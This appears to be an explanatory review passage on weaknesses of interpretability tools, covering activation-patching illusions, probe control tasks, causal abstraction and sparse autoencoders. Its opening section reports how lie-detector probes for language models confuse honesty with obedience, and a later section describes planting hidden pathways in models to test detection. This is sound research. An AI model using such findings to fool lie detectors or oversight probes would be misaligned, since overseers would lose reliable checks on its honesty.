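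Lie detectors from earlier research have similar weaknesses. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of them detect whether a model is following instructions, because honesty and obedience often go together in their training data. They built a test where the two conflict. For example, the model is told to answer a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong answer appears in square ones. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, and the exception ranked true and false answers exactly backwards on another test. The probe with the most training data, 129,776 responses, scored 0.032.

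von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe of their own on simple facts, including questions where the instructions demanded a false answer. It scored 1.000 on the brackets test, as one would expect of a probe trained to handle that conflict. Its result on role-play is more impressive. There the instructions told the model to be a flat-earther or a medieval physician, say, and the probe had to separate true answers from the character's false ones. It scored 0.976, and the best earlier probe scored 0.901.

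The researchers had also built tests for two other properties that often accompany truth: how likely the model is to give an answer, and whether the answer fits the beliefs of the character the model is playing. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe that works by asking the model "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three tests, but scored 0.171 on role-play. The probe probably relied on another property that the researchers had not tested.

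## How can an intervention produce an effect the network would not?

A probe cannot show whether a network uses the information the probe detects, so researchers also intervene by changing activations. If changing an activation changes the answer, a later part of the network must respond to it. But that part may be responding to a value the network never produces by itself. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three hidden units that returns the number it receives.

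### A three-unit network

The network multiplies its input x by the weights (1, 0, 1), which gives the hidden activations (x, 0, x). It then multiplies these by the weights (0, 2, 1) and adds up the results:

output = 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x.

Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first unit also copies the input, but it is disconnected from the output because its output weight is 0. The second unit has an output weight of 2, but it is dormant because its value is always 0.

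Suppose a researcher runs the network on 5 and patches activations from that run into a run on 1. The hidden activations are (5, 0, 5) in the first run and (1, 0, 1) in the second. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Patching the first unit gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Patching the second unit changes nothing, because it is 0 in both runs.

The researcher can also patch along the direction halfway between the first and second units, v = (0.71, 0.71, 0). The value along v is 3.54 in one run and 0.71 in the other, a difference of 2.83. Adding 2.83 × v to the old activation gives

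Adding (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The output is again 5, but the third unit still holds the old value of 1. The other 4 comes from the second unit, which is always 0 without the intervention. The first unit differed by 4 between the runs, the patch moved half of that, 2, onto the second unit, and the weight of 2 doubled it to 4. This works for every pair of inputs, so testing more pairs would not reveal the problem.

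An equal mixture of the two units has the largest effect. If v makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the amount that reaches the dormant direction is proportional to cos α × sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. DAS trains a direction for its effect on the output, so it can produce this kind of mixture.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, using a task in which the model must supply the name that a sentence mentions only once. After "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to", the right answer is Mary. Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model finds it. In layers 7 and 8, four attention heads (parallel units within the attention stages) add a signal to the residual stream. The signal depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. Three later heads use it to attend to the other name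 and copy that name to the output. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in this MLP's 3,072 interior activations. They tested it by patching between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful patch should make the model favour John.

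They measured success in two ways. The first uses logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. Here the logit difference is the score for Mary minus the score for John. It averages about 3.3, which makes Mary about 27 times as probable as John. The measure is the fraction of this difference that the patch removes:

cut = 1 − (difference after the patch) / (difference before the patch).

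At 0 percent the patch has no effect, at 100 percent the model assigns the two names equal probability, and above 100 percent it assigns John the higher probability. The other measure, interchange accuracy, is the share of patches after which John has the higher probability.

| What the researchers patched | Cut in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
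| Its connected part alone | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part alone | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The learned MLP direction shows the same pattern as the three-unit network. Patching along it removes nearly half of the model's preference for Mary, but patching the whole MLP, which includes that direction, slightly increases that preference. The disconnected part of the direction has no effect alone, but without it the direction loses more than two thirds of its effect.

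The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect when the researchers remove the part that the three later heads cannot read. The illusion is harder to create there because everything the model has computed at that token passes through the residual stream, whereas the real signal bypasses a patch in the MLP. Even so, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the residual-stream direction has a larger effect than patching the whole stream.

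The test sentences used names, objects and wording that were not in the training set, so memorisation does not explain the MLP result. The restriction to one direction does not explain it either, since a learned 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP gave a similar cut of 62 percent.

The most convincing check used an MLP with random weights, scaled to match the original's output. Makelov and colleagues left the real MLP running and added only the change that the patch caused in the random one. DAS still found a direction along which patching cut the logit difference by more than before, although the random weights had learned nothing about names.

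This is possible because of the MLP's position. It receives the name signal from the residual stream, so some of its interior activations vary with that signal. Its output weights can write in any direction of the residual stream, including the one the later heads read. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find such a direction in almost any MLP between two communicating parts of a model, whether or not that MLP takes part in the task.

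The same pattern appeared with facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, patching along a learned direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing.

This may explain a finding by Hase and colleagues about ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP's output weights. They found that such edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that, across a range of layers, an intervention along a single direction has nearly the same effect as a ROME edit. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the new answer gained less than a thousandth of the probability it could have gained. Editing a model through a dormant pathway is legitimate, since the aim is to change the model, but it is an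 illusion to conclude that the fact was stored where the edit worked.

### The reply

Wu and colleagues begin with the three-unit network, where both sides accept the third unit, (0, 0, 1), as the genuine direction. They split this direction into a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is parallel to the output weights (0, 2, 1), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the connected part alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. This is 20 percent of the full effect, so the genuine direction counts as an illusion by the test that Makelov and colleagues used on GPT-2.

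The 20 percent figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length of about 0.45. Patching along a direction normally requires stretching that part back to length 1, which makes the output 5 and preserves the whole effect. But the misleading direction then passes the test too, because its connected part points the same way as the genuine one's. Without the stretching, the misleading direction keeps 40 percent of its effect, more than the genuine direction keeps. Either way, the test fails to identify the illusion in the network meant to illustrate it.

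Makelov and colleagues had conceded that the distinction is artificial in this network because it depends on the choice of axes. One can describe the same three activations with new perpendicular axes along (1, 1, 0), (−1, 1, −2) and (−1, 1, 1). The first is the misleading direction, which in this description carries the input to the output. The activation along the second varies with the input, but the output weights cancel it, because 2 − 2 = 0. The activation along the third is always 0, but changing it would change the output. The roles have switched, and the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either description.

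Makelov and colleagues argue that GPT-2 is different because it is divided into distinct components. A similar change of axes would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of the residual stream, and earlier research suggests that attention heads and MLPs do different jobs. But the MLP itself could contain two directions that both carry the name signal and cancel each other out, in which case patching only one of them would reveal a real effect. They think this unlikely because such exact cancellation should be rare, and because the random MLP also contained a direction that worked. The random MLP shows that such a direction can exist without learning, but this doesn't rule out that the real MLP uses one.

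Wu and colleagues also argue, more generally, that a network's activations normally vary partly in directions that later weights ignore, and that there is no reason to expect a genuine representation to lie entirely outside those directions. They agree that the MLP pattern will be common, but say that because it follows from geometry, it is not an illusion "in any useful sense".

They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The model gets about 92 percent of the sentences right, and their own DAS studies have reached interchange accuracies of around 85 percent, so they regard 4.2 percent as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit difference can fall by a large fraction while the model's output barely changes. For example, it halves when the model's confidence in Mary falls from 50.5 to 50.25 percent.

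That example is far from the actual experiment. On a prompt with a logit difference of 3.3, cutting the difference by 46.7 percent lowers the odds in favour of Mary from about 27 to 1 to less than 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues also point out that four heads write the name signal and three read it, so we should not expect changing one component to reverse the answer.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got interchange accuracies of about 4 percent in the MLP and 70 percent in the residual stream. The two groups therefore agree on where GPT-2 stores the name signal. A researcher relying on interchange accuracy would have rejected the MLP direction, while one relying on the logit difference might have accepted it. Makelov and colleagues had much higher success rates in their experiments on facts, but they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts.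 Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the other prompt's answer.

Makelov and colleagues show that patching along a trained direction can have a sizeable effect even when there is good reason to think the model does not use that direction. Wu and colleagues show that researchers cannot tell which directions are misleading from the disconnected part alone. Their objection does not affect the comparison with patching the whole MLP or the result with random weights, which are the better evidence for an illusion.

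### Harmless and harmful departures

The three-unit network never produces the patched activation (3, 2, 1). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions are hard to do without creating such unnatural activations. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. With enough patches, this happens for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. In language models, Grant and colleagues found unnatural activations with DAS, with sparse autoencoders and with a simpler method that adds the average difference between two groups of activations.

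Some departures are harmless, for instance when the change has no effect on later computation. Others activate hidden pathways, and this can happen without any training. In one example, a small network sorts inputs into classes A and B, and one of its units computes max(0, a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄) from four activations. The unit is 0 for every input, because class A inputs produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1).

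To turn B into A, a researcher might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and raises the unit's activation to 0.5. The network then answers A entirely because of a unit that no natural input activates. For the other class B input, the same intervention works through a unit that class A inputs do activate, so one experiment can contain both genuine and misleading successes.

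Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. A hidden pathway is a serious objection to the claim that the network normally uses the activation, but not to the claim that an intervention can control the output. Grant and colleagues also show that an intervention may seem to work in one context but produce a different answer in another, and nobody can test every context.

Grant and colleagues reduced the departures by adding a term to DAS training that pulls patched activations towards natural ones. At low settings, the term did not make DAS less accurate. But it discourages harmless departures as well as harmful ones, and the researchers had no general method for telling the two apart.

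### Planting hidden pathways

Researchers cannot easily test such a method on an ordinary network, because they do not know which successes are genuine. So Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to about seven billion parameters. They set each planted unit to activate only when its input rises just above the highest value it reaches on any of their test prompts, so the units stay inactive on these prompts and do not change the model's answers. After a successful intervention, they switched the planted units off. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

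In one task, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

Distance from natural activations did not reliably reveal which interventions had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Neither of two distance measures exceeded an AUROC of 0.62 on any task, when guessing would give 0.5. On the he/she task they scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means that successes using the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can be enough to set off a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one. Two other measures did better in some cases but were inconsistent.

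Liu and Chen had more success looking later in the network. They repeated each intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron they monitored within the range it shows when the model naturally gives the same answer. They then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This test had AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual, with AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

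Training a direction with DAS made the problem worse on the he/she task. When Liu and Chen did this on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes depended mainly on those pathways. On the is/are task in GPT-2, where the model's own signal is strong, 7 percent or less did. DAS is at least limited to linear subspaces, whereas sufficiently flexible maps can match any network to any algorithm, according to a result Liu and Chen cite.

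Penalizing unusual activity later in the network helped. In GPT-2 on the he/she task, the penalty cut the share of successes that depended on the visible pathways from nearly all to under 5 percent, while DAS still succeeded on 87 to 89 percent of attempts.

### How common is the illusion?

Planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often it does, so Liu and Chen also applied their test to unmodified models. They treated a successful intervention as suspect if keeping the later neurons within their normal ranges reduced its effect by more than the model's typical margin between the two answers. In GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successes were suspect for any standard intervention, including whole-state patching and DAS.

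They then used DAS to search for other directions, excluding the one it had already found and one or more of the directions along which activations vary most. With one of these high-variance directions excluded, none of 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B was suspect, but 49 of 154 (about 32 percent) were in Qwen2.5-7B on the is/are task. With four excluded, 47 of 155 Qwen successes (about 30 percent) were suspect. Only about 6 percent of attempts succeeded in these Qwen tests, and the suspect successes all came from patches at the final token.

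The low rates suggest that standard interventions on simple tasks seldom depend on neurons outside their normal ranges. They are weak evidence about unusual combinations of neuron values. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion detected 80 to 94 percent of the successes that used the wrong mechanism when individual neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6 percent when only the combination was unusual. The high Qwen rate is also uncertain, because holding neurons in place can itself disturb later parts of the model, and there were no planted pathways to check the result against.

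These tests are also weak evidence about the original illusion. Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream and not inside MLPs, and Makelov and colleagues had expected illusions to be less likely in the residual stream. Liu and Chen's check might even miss the GPT-2 example. That patch writes a signal in a direction that later heads normally read, so activity after the MLP could look ordinary.

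Illusions that push individual neurons out of range therefore appear to be rare with standard interventions on the residual stream. Training a direction inside an MLP is riskier, but nobody has measured how often it misleads researchers across a broad range of tasks.

### When an ablation hides a real role

An intervention can also make a component look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model led another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might lead it to develop backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for individual attention heads on a broad range of text, though it was incomplete and varied from case to case.

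Ablating heads one at a time can also miss the backups. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, including the three that copy the name in the Mary and John task and eight known backups for them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the other 141 heads by the effect of ablating each one alone. This ranking identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.60, not much better than guessing. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the three name-copying heads were ablated raised the AUROC to 0.94.

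The low ranking may be accurate for the model's normal behaviour, since a backup may do little while the main heads are working, but it doesn't show that the backup never matters. A description of an ordinary run may be able to leave the backups out, but anyone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know about them.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this apparent repair is not a response to damage. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the score for the right answer, and a later neuron reacts to it by subtracting 1. Ablating the first neuron removes both effects, so the score falls by 3 instead of 4. The later neuron seems to have made up for part of the loss, but it has only stopped reacting to a signal that is gone.

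An ordinary ablation cannot distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because it tests only one level of damage. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal continuously in four language models that were judging whether statements were true. A setting λ of 1 left the signal as it was, 0 removed the part that distinguished true from false statements, and −1 reversed it. They fitted each later component's contribution with a straight line,

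contribution = own part + γλ.

A negative γ means the component opposes the signal. A backup that switched on only after enough damage would bend the line. Of 81 neurons and other directions later in the models, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were negative. The lines also predicted contributions at intermediate settings left out of the fit, with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range.

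On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal. This is good evidence that steady opposition can look like repair, but it does not show that all repair works this way. Three heads did not fit, and the researchers had chosen the 81 components for their links to words about truth and falsity.

Interactions like these also matter when researchers combine effects that they measured separately. Patching one head might change the logit difference by 0.5 on its own but by a different amount after another head has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one place at a time generally cannot show whether the effect will change, because it never tests the necessary combinations. When they tested those combinations on the Mary and John task,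 changing an earlier head altered a later name-copying head's effect by only 2.62 percent of its typical size in the median run, so the separate measurement was a good guide in that case.

### Synthetic images

Feature visualization carries a similar risk, because a synthetic image may strongly activate a unit even though the network processes it very differently from a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2023 that synthetic images activated units through different paths than natural images did, even in networks that had not been tampered with.

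A synthetic image can show something that the unit responds to in photographs, even if the image activates the unit through different computations. But it is weak evidence about how the network recognises that thing in a photograph.

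## How can a stand-in model mislead about the original?

Patching changes the network itself, but much of interpretability relies on a stand-in. Researchers fit a simpler model to the network, check that the two agree on the data at hand, and treat the simpler model as a description of the network. The stand-in may be a projection onto a few dimensions, a probe, an algorithm written by hand or a sparse autoencoder. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats every explanation of a network as a stand-in. A researcher specifies it by choosing which questions about the network it should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors.

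A stand-in model that has been tested only on familiar inputs may be wrong about unfamiliar ones. If it is allowed to be too flexible, it can compute the right answers by itself, and its success is then poor evidence about the network.

### Agreement that stops at unfamiliar inputs

To control what counted as unfamiliar, Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets, such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The model must predict which type closes next, so it has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The models were perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, and nearly perfect on new patterns. They were right about 75 percent of the time on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

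An attention head sets how much weight to give each earlier position by comparing a list of numbers at the current position with a similar list at the earlier one. In the second layer of these models, each list has 32 numbers and encodes nesting depth, so the head can match a closing bracket to the last opening bracket at the same depth. The researchers simplified the lists in two ways, both fitted to 1,000 training strings. One method kept only the few directions along which the lists varied most. The other grouped the lists into clusters and replaced each list with the centre of the nearest cluster.

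With only four dimensions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100 percent of the time on familiar patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, their predictions differed considerably, even though the original was still almost perfect. Simplifying by clustering produced the same kind of gap.

When the simplified models made mistakes, they tended to attend to a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. A bracket and its partner always have an even number of brackets between them, so whether a position is odd or even is a prominent feature of the lists. The simplification kept that feature but represented exact depth less precisely. Someone who relied on the four-dimensional simplification would conclude that the original model had learned a rough rule, and would predict failures that do not happen in the original.

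Keeping only the directions with the most variation is risky because a direction can vary little and still matter. Suppose one direction accounts for 90 percent of the variation and another for 1 percent. The method may drop the second even if the model uses it to tell depth 11 from depth 12. If no string in the sample is that deep, the second direction may not vary at all. Fitting the simplification to more varied strings would help with the missing depths, but not necessarily with features that are weak in all strings.

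A third simplification, which doesn't need to be fitted to data, made the head attend only to its single best match. It matched the original on everything except the deepest strings, where it did slightly better. The original sometimes gave too much attention to other brackets even when it ranked the right one first, and the simplification removed that flaw.

Friedman and colleagues also found gaps in a more realistic task. They trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time and tested the result on JavaScript, PHP and Go. On characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified model agreed with it consistently more often in Java than in the other languages. The worst case was a head that helps the model copy a name used earlier in the function, where simplification cut agreement on repeated words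 to 75 percent in Java and as low as 61 percent in the other languages. A careful researcher would already have noticed a problem at 75 percent, so the bracket result, with its near-perfect agreement, is more worrying.

The gap did not always appear. It was absent on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because human programmers leave other clues about which bracket comes next. In a third task, turning instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, the gap was small on longer sequences and absent on a new verb. All of these models were small, and simplifying a whole circuit at once, which nobody did, might have made the gaps larger.

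### Probes that learn the task

A probe is also a stand-in, and researchers noticed early that the probe, rather than the network, might be computing the property it detects. A network's activations usually preserve most of the input, so a flexible probe trained on enough examples can learn to compute almost any property of the input from those activations.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. They defined

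selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the largest can learn nonsense labels nearly as well as grammatical ones. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer of the network seems to represent parts of speech better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that the word itself is easier to recognise there.

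Low selectivity does not show that the information is missing, since a probe that could have memorised the labels may still have read them from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but criticises the design of this control. The control gives each word one fixed random label, although a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the task tests memory and hardly resembles language.

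Later researchers have adapted the control to the particular shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often early in the reasoning, so a probe might detect only the activation's position. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes did better than this control, so position cannot fully explain their performance. Their AUROCs were higher by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

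### Algorithms that fit any network

Intervention experiments can also succeed because of a fitted component rather than the network being studied, although they were meant to avoid the weaknesses of probes. In causal abstraction, the framework behind DAS, a researcher writes down an algorithm with intermediate variables and tests whether the network implements it. An alignment map translates the network's activations into new numbers, some of which represent a variable in the algorithm. The researcher patches those numbers, translates the result back into activations, and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. DAS uses a linear map, specifically a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

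Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction the test is empty. A perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the task, provided that:

- one could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with texts;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- in every layer, some choice of activations would produce each possible output;
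- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The second and third conditions roughly explain why this works. Because the activations identify the input, a flexible map can recover the input and output the value that the algorithm's variable would have. Swapping in a value from another run often creates a combination of values that no input produces. The map can then translate this combination into any activations that yield the required answer. The map works like a lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting.

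The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, so they also tried to train one. They used the Mary and John task and an algorithm whose single variable records whether the repeated name came first or second. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the map was an invertible neural network. On models with random weights, interchange accuracy reached 100 percent at every size. They could also fit the algorithm, less perfectly, to fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but with the most flexible map, the algorithm fitted that model almost perfectly from the start of training.

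Linear maps behaved much better. They came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. This is some evidence for using DAS with linear maps. But their accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's, which suggests that they too can partly learn the task. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively convincing but say they cannot justify that intuition formally.

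The choice of map can also change where a variable seems to be. In a small network that checks whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, linear maps found the intermediate variables in the early layers but worked less well in the third. With flexible maps, the difference between layers disappeared. Flexible maps also reached more than 80 percent accuracy on a random version of the network. Accuracy for one other algorithm stayed near 50 percent with every map, and the researchers suspect their flexible map was not powerful enough to fit it.

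When the training and test sentences for the language models used different sets of names, the flexible map's accuracy was low, which exposed it as a lookup table. Testing on new sentences that reuse the old names is therefore too easy. But a test with new names can still miss an illusion, since the misleading MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 worked on names that were not used to train it.

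### Dictionaries of different sizes

A sparse autoencoder can have both problems. Researchers fit it to activations from one body of text, and the pressure to keep few entries active affects how it divides those activations. If the entries were the network's own units, autoencoders of different sizes should at least yield the same units.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, whose dictionaries had between 768 and 98,304 entries. They copied entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured how the reconstruction error changed. If the error falls, the entry has added information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary probably already had the information, which the reconstruction now includes twice.

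Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers counted an entry in the larger dictionary as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller one (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 entries in one SAE, or 43 percent, were missing from the SAE with 768 entries. An earlier forum post on the work, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the share as about 35 percent, though it reports the same count of 657. The post also calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary, and the researchers lowered it to 0.4 for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B.

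The entries missing from the smaller SAE carry information, since adding all 657 of them reduced its error by almost 10 percent. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE has nothing similar. When the "make sure" entry was active, error was 0.59 higher than usual in the smaller SAE and 0.29 higher in the larger one.

The larger SAEs also split up information the smaller ones already have. A single entry for weekdays in the smallest dictionary becomes separate ones for Monday, Tuesday and so on in a dictionary with 49,152 entries. Other entries, like "plural subject" in the grammar example, combine several from a smaller dictionary. To separate these combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of the first. It broke the entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with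 a capital E. Given only descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

This is good evidence that the entries can be divided, but weaker evidence about the network. The second SAE accounted for only 55 percent of the variation among the directions. Even if the network treats Einstein as a single unit, its later layers would still need the information that he was a scientist, so his direction might well overlap with the one for scientists. The second SAE is also designed, like the first, to keep few entries active, and there is no reason to regard its parts as the network's real units.

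A dictionary's features depend on the SAE's random starting weights as well as its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in those weights. When the SAEs had about 131,000 entries and were trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30 percent of their features. Leask and colleagues had found 94 percent overlap between SAEs of equal size on GPT-2, but their dictionaries were much smaller and were trained with a penalty on activity. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with such a penalty vary less than those that keep a fixed number of entries active.

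### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE never rebuilds an activation exactly. The activation h is the sum of the reconstruction and an error,

h = ĥ + e,

and the labelled entries describe only ĥ. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, going from 768 to 98,304 entries reduced the average squared error from 2.72 to 1.14. A dictionary 128 times as large thus removed 58 percent of the error.

The error e is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides it into features the SAE has not learned yet, dense parts of the activation that a few entries cannot capture, and mistakes the SAE introduces. A linear map can predict part of e from the original activation. That part seems to consist mostly of missing features and dense parts, while the rest seems to be mostly the SAE's own mistakes. So if a researcher finds no entry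 for a concept, the network may still represent it in e.

### Replacement models

The error matters even more when researchers use dictionaries to trace how a network reaches an answer. *Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, uses a replacement model, a copy of the network in which more readable components called transcoders replace the MLPs. Transcoders resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads from one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the words and active features influence one another and the answer.

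Before drawing the graph, researchers adjust the replacement model to the prompt. They freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original run and add error terms to correct the transcoders' output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the adjusted model matches the original exactly only because the error terms absorb whatever the transcoders miss. It would match however bad the transcoders were, so the match is no evidence that they are right. *Circuit Tracing* reports that without these corrections, even the replacement model with Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder agreed with the original's top prediction on only about half of prompts.

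Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. Completeness is the share of the influence on each node that comes from features or words instead of errors, averaged over the graph with more weight on important nodes. Replacement is the share of influence that travels from the words to the answer without passing through an error. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), three kinds of transcoder had completeness scores of about 0.9 over 100 prompts but replacement scores of only 0.58 to 0.62. Errors that accumulate over several steps can produce a gap this large. If a tenth of the influence came from errors at each step, the share free of errors after five steps would be 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports higher scores for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8.

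Even a graph without errors would not explain why the network attended where it did, because the attention patterns are frozen. In the Mary and John task, such a graph could show Mary's name moving to the output, but not why the heads attended to Mary instead of John, which is the difficult part of the task.

A graph can provide a hypothesis about one prompt. Researchers can test it with tools such as *circuit-tracer*, which lets them set a feature to a chosen value and see how the model's output changes. A change that matches the graph's prediction is far better evidence than an exact match produced by error terms, though the test has the usual weaknesses of an intervention.

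### The case for dictionaries

Defenders of dictionaries can accept most of this and still argue that dictionaries are useful approximations. Paulo and Belrose call the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the model truly uses, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers the best answer to the instability problem. It compares SAEs across starting weights, models, layers and dictionary sizes on a large scale. The features that reappeared from one SAE to the next carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually, and many responded to rare details of spelling or form. They also tended to lie in the same subspaces each time. Two SAEs can have different individual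 entries that cover the same region, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. If so, claims about a stable feature or a whole subspace are better supported than claims about an arbitrary single entry. Stability alone does not show that the network uses a feature as a unit, though, since SAEs with the same biases could produce the same error every time.

In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred an SAE's weights between small and large models using a simple mapping between their residual streams. This suggests that an SAE captures something about activations that is not specific to one model. The transfer is better evidence that the models arrange their activations similarly than that either model uses the SAE's dictionary entries in its computation.

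Replacement models can also match the original much more than half the time. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next token as the original 98.7 percent of the time. The researchers measured this on 50 prompts for each stage of their task, which was appropriate because their claims were about that task. But the four-dimensional bracket model scored nearly 100 percent on the same kind of measurement, so a high score doesn't guarantee a match on other prompts.

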